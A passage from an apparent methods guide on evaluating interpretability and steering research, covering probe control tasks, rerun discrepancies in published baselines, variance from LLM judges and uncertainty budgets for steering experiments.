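A probe can score well because the activations contain the property or because the probe has enough parameters to memorise its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each distinct word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

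| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large network could have achieved most of its score by memorising. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to extract there.

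Low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that reached 74 per cent on random labels. This made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe, since the activations may contain information that helps predict those labels.

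Control tasks also need something that recurs between the training and test data. In many current experiments every text is new, so random labels assigned to texts can't carry over to the test set, and every probe would score at chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position as the recurring feature. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead the model to the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can use position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful signal. The real probes beat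 this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

High selectivity rules out memorisation, but a probe may still be detecting a property correlated with the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. The evaluation-awareness probes that could succeed by detecting multiple-choice questions might be highly selective, because the activations do encode whether a question is multiple-choice.

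A classifier that sees only the text helps detect such shortcuts. Jung and colleagues trained probes to predict the types of coming story events and compared them with classifiers based on text embeddings, numerical summaries of the story so far. For the next event in OLMo's stories, the probe had an average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) of 0.70, compared with 0.61 for the better text classifier and 0.47 for a constant guess. Comparing the probe only with the constant guess would overstate what the activations add. In all four models, the probes beat the constant guess for at least four events ahead, but they reliably beat both text classifiers only for the next event. A stronger text classifier might close even that gap.

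A probe that passes all these controls can still be a poor steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from the best probe to the difference of averages, at the same KL divergence. For truthfulness, the near-optimal probe direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of averages, although it separated true answers from false ones much better.

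### Which control answers which question

| Question | Comparison | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did adding the vector change the behaviour? | The same setup at α = 0 | Whether its direction mattered |
| Would most other directions do the same? | Random directions matched by KL divergence | Whether related directions work as well |
| Would any common variation in the activations do the same? | Principal-subspace directions | Whether the training labels mattered |
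| Do the training labels matter? | Sign-randomised vectors with balanced signs | Whether the vector follows the concept or a word that always accompanies it |
| Does the effect depend on the vector's sign? | The reversed vector | Which concept it represents |
| Does the vector follow the meaning or the answer letter? | Remapped answer letters | Whether the effect appears in free text |
| Does it correct mistakes or just contradict people? | Cases where the user is right | Whether other vectors do the same |
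| Is steering worth using? | A prompt that asks for the behaviour | What the vector represents |
| Did the probe memorise its labels? | A control task | Whether it detects a correlated property |
| Do the activations add anything to the text? | A text-only classifier | Whether the model uses the information |

The run at α = 0 has to come from the team's own setup, because unsteered scores for the same model can differ between studies. The comparisons with α = 0, the reversed vector and a prompt each take only one run of the test, which in the doubt experiment means generating and judging 100 answers. Comparing the vector with 99 random directions, enough for a p-value of 0.01, would take 9,900 answers. If the team also used sign-randomised vectors, it could calculate their cosines with its own vector from the saved activations, without running the model, and see how many were near copies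 of it before generating any answers.

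## Documented cases of baselines that do not match

When researchers rerun a published comparison, they sometimes get a very different score for one of the methods, and the claimed gain shrinks or disappears. The clearest cases come from language-model training, where researchers have traced errors to particular settings and single lines of code. Reruns in steering research have also found large discrepancies in scores, but most remain unexplained.

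### Steering methods

DoLa is a method for making models more factual without adding a vector. It favours next tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the final layer. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) reran it with Llama 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with plausible but false answers, and measured the share of probability the model gave to the correct answers. Without DoLa, this share was 0.41 in both the original study and the rerun. With DoLa, it was 0.64 in the original and 0.52 in the rerun.

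The cause was a missing softmax. DoLa scores a token by the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, and the original evaluation summed these scores over each answer as if they were log-probabilities. Without normalisation, an answer could score higher or lower just because of its length. Adding the softmax cut the gain from 0.23 to 0.11. The unsteered scores agreed, so a team that checked only the baseline would have missed the error.

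The remaining gain mostly did not carry over to other models. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten. DoLa changed the scores of six by at most 0.01 and lowered those of two Qwen 2 models by 0.07 and 0.17. Only Pythia 6.9B improved as much as Llama 7B, and its accuracy on a second factuality test fell from 51 to 48 per cent. These results use the best settings found for each model, which should favour DoLa.

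Da Silva and colleagues also tested function vectors and task vectors, two ways of compressing worked examples of a task into a vector, on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse. The original studies had used only a handful of models. Their results may be correct for those models, but they don't support a claim about language models in general.

The most disputed case involves sparse autoencoders (SAEs). AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well different methods steer a model towards 500 concepts. An LLM judge gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, fluency and following the instruction, and the final score is their harmonic mean. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with a single SAE feature scored below 0.2, while prompting scored almost 1.1.

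In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that the benchmark had used poorly chosen features. They kept only features that strongly promoted their associated words when amplified. They also reran the original test with all the features.

| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | AxBench, all features | Rerun, all features | Rerun, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
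| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The paper describes this as a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench. But at layer 31, three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 was present before feature selection. Selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores may differ because AxBench did not release its instructions, so they had to sample their own, or because the LLM judge is unstable. Other teams have come closer to the original figures. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports 0.140 for unfiltered features in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, against AxBench's 0.151. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, retested 100 random features in Gemma 2 9B and found the results largely consistent with AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a method closely related to ReFT-r1, which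 AxBench also tested, and scored it with the benchmark's own script. It scored 0.504 and 0.633 on the two model sizes, close to the 0.509 and 0.630 that AxBench reported for ReFT-r1. The judge therefore seems fairly stable, and the higher baseline is probably due to something specific to Arad and colleagues' setup.

This weakens their claim that selected SAE features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, 0.470 to 0.401. The ReFT-r1 score came from AxBench's run and might also have been higher in their own setup. The average for the selected features also covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the ReFT-r1 average covers all 500. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures in *From Input to Output* imply that the same filter did about 6 per cent worse than no filter, on average across the different shares of features retained.

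Jørgensen and Hansen still found that SAEs could steer much better than AxBench had reported. They labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a steering strength for each feature instead of using the same one for all. The SAEs scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but remained below prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so part of the improvement may come from the labels describing simpler concepts.

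A rerun can give different results even when it uses the original code. Heyman and Vandeputte ran a steering method by Stolfo and colleagues that makes models follow formatting instructions. Every answer came from greedy decoding, and a script checked whether it followed the instruction. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed when the prompt contained no instruction, averaged over instruction types.

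| Model | Unsteered | Stolfo's method, published | Stolfo's method, rerun | Heyman and Vandeputte's method, one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 39.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 14.1 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 28.9 | 30.8 | 47.5 |

On Gemma 2 2B, this version of the new method beats the published score by 8.9 points but is level with the rerun. Heyman and Vandeputte don't identify what caused the discrepancy. Random sampling and an inconsistent judge can't explain it, because the test used neither, and rounding rarely changes a score by nine points. Their main conclusion still holds, because another version of their method scored between 54.9 and 66.1 on the four models, well above both the published and rerun scores.

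### Probes

Several studies had suggested that SAE features make better inputs for probes than raw activations. To test this, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

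The SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but some of those wins were probably luck, because adding it to the methods to choose from slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no average improvement when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. They had looked promising for finding mislabelled data and for detecting properties spread over several tokens, but this advantage came from weak baselines, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results from simple methods after improving them. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

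A released probe can also fail to reproduce its own published score. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) released the weights of probes that stop a model's response when they detect harmful content. A reproducibility table compares how often each probe stopped the model on 40 test prompts. For Mistral 7B, the published figure was 82 per cent, but the released weights gave 12 per cent and a probe retrained on the original data gave 80 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published figure was 82 per cent, the released weights gave 92 per cent and the retrained probe gave 82 per cent. For the other five models, the figures matched to within two points.

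Mitra attributes the two mismatches to changes in library versions and lists the versions used for the check (PyTorch 2.4.1, Transformers 5.5.4 and Python 3.11). Retraining recovered the Mistral score, but the new probe read layer 1 instead of layer 11. Even when the probe was retrained at layer 11, its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 to the released one.

Mitra added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so none of these percentages is reliable evidence of how well the probes work. The close match between 80 and 82 doesn't make either figure more reliable, because the same faulty code may have produced both.

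### Baselines in language-model training

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on using reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, some of which reported gains even from random rewards. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the model developer's own figures or with standardised tests. Most of the papers reported baselines that were too low, and in several cases the trained model scored below the correctly measured baseline.

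One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH500. Before this training, the model scored about 49 per cent in that paper and 64.3 per cent in a standardised test. The paper reported gains of 28.8 points from rewarding correct answers, 21.4 from random rewards and 16.4 from rewarding only the answer's format. Measured from the higher baseline, those gains would be about 14, 6 and 1 points.

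That calculation assumes a better test setup would raise only the untrained model's score. It might raise the trained model's score too, and the only way to find out is to run both models in the same setup. The comparison therefore shows that the papers had not established their gains, but the gains may still be real. Chandak and colleagues point to unsuitable prompt formats, poor extraction of answers, the wrong temperature and different limits on answer length. If correcting these settings improves the untrained model as much as training does, training may mostly have taught the model the test's format. *Mirage or Method?* adds that whether such surprising results hold depends on how well the model could do the task before training.

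The standardised figure of 64.3 comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which retested many reasoning models in one setup. The original papers had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and between 1 and 64 answers per question. The reported gains for one group of models, OpenRS, were 10 to 15 points over a small DeepSeek model. In the retest, the DeepSeek model solved an average of 28.7 per cent of the AIME'24 problems over ten seeds, and the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 per cent. None of the differences was statistically significant.

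Hochlehnert and colleagues measured several possible causes of the OpenRS gap but did not trace it to a single one. Cutting answers off too early and leaving out the chat template both lowered scores. The same model's score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Changing the evaluation software lowered one model's score from 22.2 to 17.7 per cent and left another's at 26.6.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that some gains held up. DeepScaleR, trained from the same DeepSeek model as OpenRS, scored significantly higher than that model across the tests. One reinforcement-learning method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 64.3 to 79.4 per cent, although the developer's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions, also produced consistent improvements.

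In the best-explained case, the baseline was supervised fine-tuning. Several papers had reported that mixing it with reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in the software that trained the baselines. The larger one was in DeepSpeed, a library that can save memory by processing each batch in pieces and adding up their gradients, which determine how to adjust the model's weights. Because of a misplaced line of code, DeepSpeed passed on only the first piece's gradients. The second bug, in OpenRLHF, gave every piece equal weight even when some contained much more text than others.

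With both bugs, the fine-tuned model averaged 48.3 per cent on six tests. Fixing the DeepSpeed bug raised this to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on verl, a separate program that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baseline. On the mathematics tests, the corrected two-stage method averaged 57.0 per cent, compared with the 53.2 reported for the best mixed method. This reversed the papers' conclusion for mathematics, although one mixed method still led on science and general knowledge, by 62.5 to 59.9.

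That method's paper had a weak baseline for another reason. Its fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times lower, a batch twice as large and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues copied these settings, the average was 5.5 points lower than with better ones. Correcting the settings reduces the method's lead over fine-tuning from 7.6 points to 2.1.

### What caused the mismatches

Most of the known causes fall into five groups.

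| Cause | Cases | Which score was wrong or unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Unsuitable formats in the reinforcement-learning papers | Baseline |
| Decoding | Wrong temperatures or length limits in the same papers | Baseline |
| Answer extraction and scoring | Poor extraction in the same papers | Baseline |
| | DoLa's missing softmax | Steered |
| Software | The DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF bugs | Baseline |
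| | The Mistral probe, if library versions were responsible | Probe |
| Selection | Function and task vectors tested on few models | Steered |
| | SAE probes compared with weak classifiers; a poorly tuned learning rate | Baseline |
| Unknown | AxBench's SAE features; Stolfo and colleagues' method | Unclear |

The notebook with two prompt layouts, from the study of evaluation awareness, also belongs in the prompt category. Readers can often spot a problem with the prompt, decoding or answer extraction if the paper lists its settings. A software bug is harder to find because the settings can all be correct. Limozin and colleagues found theirs by comparing separate programs. Selection differs from the other causes because the comparison can mislead even when every number is accurate.

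Most of these errors affected only one side of the comparison, so subtracting the baseline result could not cancel them. They also mostly favoured the new method. One likely reason is that researchers look harder for mistakes when their method does badly than when the baseline does.

### Testing whether two results agree

Laboratories that measure the same object can check whether their results agree by calculating

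E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, usually with k = 2. If E_n is between −1 and 1, the results agree within their stated uncertainties. Otherwise, at least one laboratory has probably missed a source of error or underestimated its uncertainty. The formula applies when the two results have independent errors.

Limozin and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model three times in each program. The corrected OpenRLHF averaged 54.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and verl averaged 53.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing each standard deviation by √3 and multiplying by 2 gives expanded uncertainties of 0.23 and 0.12, so

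E_n = (54.0 − 53.8) / √(0.23² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.8

The two programs' results agree. For the version with both bugs, which averaged 48.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, E_n is about −5.9. Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, so a stricter test would use coverage factors of about 3.2 and 4.2 for the two comparisons. E_n would then be 0.5 and −2.8, and the conclusions would be the same. These uncertainties cover variation between training runs but not the choice of test questions, which is appropriate here because both programs were tested on the same questions.

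Neither AxBench nor Arad and colleagues give an uncertainty for their SAE scores in the published comparison, but we can calculate an upper limit for the part due to sampling. Scores between 0 and 2 with mean m have a variance of at most m(2 − m). For 500 independent concepts, the standard uncertainty of the difference at layer 31 is therefore at most 0.042. The difference was 0.247, so |E_n| is at least 2.9. At layer 20 it is at least 1.2. A different random sample of instructions is very unlikely to explain the gap at layer 31, so some other part of the setup probably differed.

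Agreement between baselines is weaker evidence that they are correct when teams share software or data. Several of the papers that reported the faulty fine-tuning baseline had followed the same training setup, and at least one had taken its baseline figures from another paper, so their baselines could agree closely and all be too low.

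## Which sources of variation are largest?

When LLM judges score open-ended answers, disagreement between the judges is often the largest source of uncertainty. The choice of questions and the prompt wording tend to matter more when a program can check the answers. These findings come from evaluations in which nobody altered the model's activations. The few steering studies that varied several sources together left out others, so a steering team still needs to run its own pilot.

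### From a pilot to a better design

Generalizability theory comes from educational testing, where a student's mark depends on the examiner and the essay question as well as on the student. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to a Chinese language exam and describes its two stages. A generalizability study estimates how much variance each source contributes. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict the error of other designs.

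The first stage works best with a crossed design, in which every judge scores every item several times. Repeated scores from one judge on one item give the residual variance, σ_e². The item averages and the judge averages give σ_i² and σ_j², after a correction for the noise they contain. What remains is the interaction, σ_ij². Two judges can each call 94 per cent of answers safe and still disagree about which answers are unsafe. If the items and judges are random samples, the average score over n_i items, n_j judges and n_r repeats has the variance

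σ_i²/n_i + σ_j²/n_j + σ_ij²/(n_i n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i n_j n_r)

For a decision study, the researcher puts other values of n_i, n_j and n_r into this formula. Because of the division, a source's share of the variance of one score can differ greatly from its share of the variance of the average. Suppose consistent differences between judges make up 2 per cent of the variance of a single score. With 100 items and one judge, the formula divides the other 98 per cent by 100 but leaves the 2 per cent undivided, so differences between judges account for about two thirds of the variance of the average.

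### Safety labels and multiple-choice answers

Messing collected answers from four models to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and removed three refusals, which left 141 answers. Three LLM judges labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five judging instructions, which differed only in wording, and three temperatures. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12. The answers stayed fixed, so only the judges' wording and temperature varied, not those of the models under test.

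Disagreement between judges about particular items was the largest component, at 43.9 per cent. Prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5 per cent. A second experiment used 200 questions from MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, with five wordings, three temperatures, three tested models and eight repeats. A program checked the answers, so the experiment needed no judge.

| Source | Safety labels (%) | MMLU answers (%) |
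|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 22.1 | 49.6 |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 44.2 | – |
| Tested models differing on particular items | – | 20.6 |
| Repeats with identical settings | 28.5 | 19.8 |
| Wording affecting particular items differently | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Everything else | 1.2 | 2.5 |

(The safety column leaves out consistent differences between judges and between temperatures, which is why it gives 44.2 instead of 43.9.)

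The disagreement component remained between 33 and 45 per cent whichever judge Messing left out, which suggests that no single weak judge caused it. On a separate set of 24 items, three frontier models disagreed more (60.6 per cent) than the original judges (23.8 per cent). The original judges' share was much lower than on the 141 items, so figures from so few items are rough.

In the decision study, doubling the number of items would reduce the variance of the average safety rate by 38.7 per cent. Using one judge instead of three would increase the variance by 106 per cent, and adding five repeats would barely change it. A design with three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49 per cent compared with one wording, one judge and no repeats, at nine times the cost. The full experiment, at 120 times the cost, would cut the standard error by only another 3 per cent.

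Messing concludes that prompt wording is not the bottleneck, but by these figures it matters more than its share of the variance in single scores suggests. If every component were inversely proportional to the number of items, doubling the items would halve the variance. The reduction is only 38.7 per cent, so about 23 per cent of the original variance doesn't depend on the number of items. In Messing's formula, the terms that don't depend on it all involve wording.

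The effect is stronger on MMLU. Wording's average effect accounts for 0.5 per cent of the variance of a single answer, and differences in its effect between models account for another 1.5. When one model is tested on 200 questions in one wording, averaging leaves those 2 per cent unchanged but shrinks the components that vary by question to about 0.4 per cent, so wording would supply about five sixths of the variance of the average. Messing generated the wordings with an LLM, which may make them more alike than wordings from different researchers, and describes the estimates as a lower bound. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also reports that three prompting strategies contributed little variance compared with other sources, but that doesn't guarantee a small effect on an average.

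Messing tested how far ordinary intervals fall short by treating each combination of wording, temperature and judge (or tested model) as a separate experiment, which gave 45 experiments per test. The target was the average over all setups, except on MMLU, where it was the average over all setups for the same model. The third test asked judges to rate the political ideology of answers from 1 to 5.

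| Test | Width of ordinary interval compared with full one (%) | Ordinary intervals containing the target (%) | Full intervals containing the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43 | 93 | 93 |
| Safety | 57 | 80 | 93 |
| Ideology ratings | 59 | 49 | 93 |

The ordinary MMLU intervals often contained the target despite their width because two of the three models were hardly sensitive to wording. All 45 experiments also used the same items, while the ordinary interval allows for a new sample of items. With new items, the interval would probably contain the target less often than the table shows.

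The percentages also depend on whether the analysis uses probabilities or log odds. When Messing analysed the safety labels in log odds instead of probabilities, the judges' disagreement about particular items rose from 44 to 87 per cent of the variance. The judges called 94 per cent of the answers safe, and at rates that high, small differences in probability are large differences in log odds. For example, multiplying the odds by ten raises a rate of 50 per cent to 91, but a rate of 98 per cent only to 99.8. Messing warns against applying either percentage to tests with other base rates.

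A pilot's ranking of the sources is more reliable than its exact figures. Messing used a subset of 30 items and three wordings from the ideology experiment to predict the error of the full design. The prediction was 25.5 per cent too low for ratings and within 5.8 per cent for choices between two answers. In both cases, the largest component in the pilot was also the largest in the full results. These pilots came from the same data as the full results, so a new pilot might do worse.

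### How much variation do LLM judges add?

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) asked five models the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, ten times each. The same five models then scored every answer from 1 to 10. Consistent differences between judges made up 22 per cent of the variance of a single score for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers. When one judge scored one answer to each question, these differences made up 96 per cent of the variance of Qwen's benchmark score, and more than 94 per cent for every other model.

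A steering team can avoid much of this by using the same judge for both arms, because the judge's general leniency then cancels out. But the judge may still favour one arm. Gemini 3 Flash beat Qwen by 2.7 points when Gemini or Claude was the judge, but tied with it when Qwen was the judge. The stronger models were closer together, with Gemini leading GPT-5.2 by 0.1 to 0.2 points according to four judges but trailing by 0.5 when GPT-5.2 was the judge.

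Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges, so that each scores an equal share of the answers. This takes no more judge calls than using one judge and cancels the judges' average differences. With five judge calls per question, a single judge picked a different top model from the full panel 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for rotation. In a steering experiment, the same judge should score both arms' answers to a given question, so that rotation doesn't add differences between judges to the measured effect.

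Yagubyan (2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*) measured how consistently two OpenAI models, acting as judges, score the same text. The models scored two fixed answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times. Differences between tasks made up 55.3 per cent of the variance, and variation within tasks made up the other 44.7 per cent. Yagubyan interprets the between-task variance as differences in quality and the within-task variance as noise.

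That split only roughly separates signal from noise. If a judge consistently overrates an answer, the mistake counts as signal. The noise share is also higher than the 42 and 23 per cent implied by the two judges' separate results, so it may include differences between the judges or between the two answers. Nearly all the answers were good, with averages above 9 out of 10. A wider range of quality would lower the noise share even if the judges were no more consistent.

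Random noise in a judge's scores is less of a problem than consistent differences between judges because it averages out. A single score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points within a task, which falls to 0.06 for an average over 100 independently scored answers. But repetition can't remove disagreement between judges. When Yagubyan's judges chose between two answers, their majority verdicts after 50 trials differed on seven of the 29 tasks.

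Researchers also need to check that each repeat produces a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that a service between the researcher and the judges had returned stored responses for 99.8 per cent of the repeats. The judges therefore seemed perfectly consistent until Anand checked the response identifiers.

Repeated trials can add more variation than the judge does. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, reports that repeated trials of the same scenario contributed 40 to 80 per cent of the variance in judge-scored measures, more than the choice of scenario did. The share was 53 to 100 per cent for program-scored measures. Steered agents that take many steps may show a similar pattern.

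### Measuring systems instead of answers

Messing's framework treats the item as the object of measurement, meaning that the test should detect differences between items. This suits a researcher who wants to label answers correctly. Anand argues that a benchmark should instead detect differences between systems, meaning models with particular prompts. *AI Cartography* (2026) argues more generally that the decision being made determines which variance is true and which is error. Questions that are harder for every system don't affect a comparison between two systems.

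Anand's study used 350,000 judgments, with up to nine judges scoring answers from 0 to 5 three times each. On the public benchmarks, the answers came from 42 systems. For a comparison on the same items and judges, the error variance is

σ_δ² = σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i n_j n_r)

Here s stands for the system, i for the item and j for the judge. The general leniency of a judge has dropped out, but σ_sj² remains, which measures how differently the judges rank the systems. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from real differences between systems:

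Eρ² = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_δ²)

With one judge and unlimited items, reliability can rise only to σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²). For MT-Bench questions under a general scoring instruction, this ceiling was 0.60 for a pool of all nine judges, which included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. For the six current models, it was just below the conventional threshold of 0.8, though it rounds to 0.80. Reaching the threshold with 30 items took 25 judges from the larger pool but five from the smaller one, so a reliability figure means little unless the researcher says which judges it covers.

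Changing the instruction took fewer resources than adding judges. When Anand repeated the test with MT-Bench's instruction, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed on matched data fell from 18 to three.

Asking judges to choose between two answers improved reliability even more. When Anand compared 11 systems with a fixed baseline, the one-judge ceiling rose to 0.986 (95 per cent interval 0.934 to 1). But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A team that compares steered and unsteered answers this way should therefore show judges every pair in both orders.

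Messing found the opposite when judges compared the ideology of two answers. Variance related to judges rose from 14.5 per cent with ratings to 49.7 per cent with paired choices. Much of the conflict arises because the studies differ in their object of measurement. Depending on the setup, one judge chose the answer labelled A 5 to 15 per cent of the time and another chose it 55 to 71 per cent of the time. Messing counts this difference as error, but it cancels in Anand's comparison if it affects every system equally. The studies also asked about different properties, and judges may agree more about quality than ideology.

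Anand calculates the smallest difference a test can detect as 1.96·√(2σ_δ²). With one judge and MT-Bench's full 80 questions, this was 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale, which is larger than all 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected. Some of those improvements may still be real, because the 0.54 figure includes judge disagreements about 42 very different systems. Judges probably disagree less about two versions of the same model, which is what a steering experiment compares.

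### One benchmark or all similar questions?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related choice. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The best estimate may be the same for both, but its uncertainty differs.

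The variance of a generalized accuracy estimate includes both terms of the earlier two-level formula, σ_b²/N and σ_w²/(NK). For benchmark accuracy it includes only the second, because the questions are fixed. With 100 questions whose true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten answers to each, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 3.2 for generalized accuracy. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √N, gives 3.2 points, which is too large for a claim about the benchmark itself. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

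Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. A simple version is

log(p_mi / (1 − p_mi)) = a_m + b_i

where p_mi is model m's chance of answering question i correctly, a_m is the model's ability and b_i is how easy the question is. The model is mixed because it estimates a separate ability for each model but treats the questions as random draws from a wider population. It uses the results of all 22 models to learn about the questions, so its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages. This gain depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulty.

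Two tests with the same average score can differ in where their variation comes from. Models scored about 83 per cent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their scores on the table problems varied more between questions but less between attempts at the same question. Adding questions therefore reduces uncertainty more for the table problems, while repeating questions reduces it more for the arguments.

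Most readers would take the doubt experiment's result as a claim about similar questions too, so its uncertainty should be the generalized kind.

### What may carry over to steering

*MetaSteer* (2026) comes closest to a crossed steering experiment. Three judges scored steered answers from several methods and agreed strongly (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a second task with open-ended answers, most of the variance came from differences between concepts, and less came from the model and the judge. The judges used the scale differently but ranked the methods consistently. This suggests that, as in Anand's formula, differences in judges' leniency largely cancel when researchers compare methods. The analysis does not separate the effects of prompt templates, repeated answers or refitted vectors.

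*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a larger wording effect for two closely matched methods. On the same 50 items, the judge preferred a corrected version of steering in 40, 48 or 66 per cent of cases, depending on how its instruction was worded. These three rates have a standard deviation of 13 points, so the paper treats them as a measure of wording effects and not as evidence that either method is better. This doesn't contradict Messing's small shares for wording, because a judge has little else to base its choice on when the answers are closely matched.

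Other steering studies measure one source of variation well and leave out the rest. Yang and colleagues resampled concepts 5,000 times to calculate the intervals around their sweeps of steering strength, but these intervals don't include the variation from using a new vector or another judge. They support their choice of judge with an earlier check in which five people scored 30 steered answers. The judge's correlation with the people was 0.58, about the same as the people's correlation with each other (0.57). This agreement is only moderate, and it may not hold for other behaviours. In Luo and colleagues' audit, for example, a free-text judge performed poorly.

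The same formulas apply to steering experiments, but the percentages will probably differ. Strong steering can produce repetitive or incoherent text, and judges may disagree about whether such text shows doubt. Steering also changes the share of answers that show doubt. If that share rises from 50 to 95 per cent, the relative sizes of the variance components can differ between the unsteered and steered arms even if the judges behave the same way in both.

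Ordinary evaluations also have no steering vector to refit, so Messing, Anand, and Zhu and colleagues had no reason to include the choice of training prompts, which Braun tested, as a source of variation. A pilot for a claim about a steering method therefore also needs several independently fitted vectors. The team should estimate the variance components from the steered-minus-baseline differences.

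## A worked uncertainty budget for a steering experiment

An invented steering experiment finds an effect of 16 points. If the team counts only its questions and sampled answers as sources of uncertainty, the effect is 2.1 times its standard uncertainty, which most papers would call significant. The ratio falls to 1.6 when the team also counts its choice of prompt format, training pairs and judge. Factories have long used gauge studies to estimate sources of variation like these, and the same arithmetic works for steering with a few changes.

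### How a factory gauge study works

A factory can use a gauge study to find out how far to trust its micrometer readings of a part's thickness. Typically, two or more operators each measure the same three to ten parts two or three times. *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies* (Wheeler, 2011) traces the procedure to General Motors in the 1960s. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body, took it over in 1989, and it spread to many other industries.

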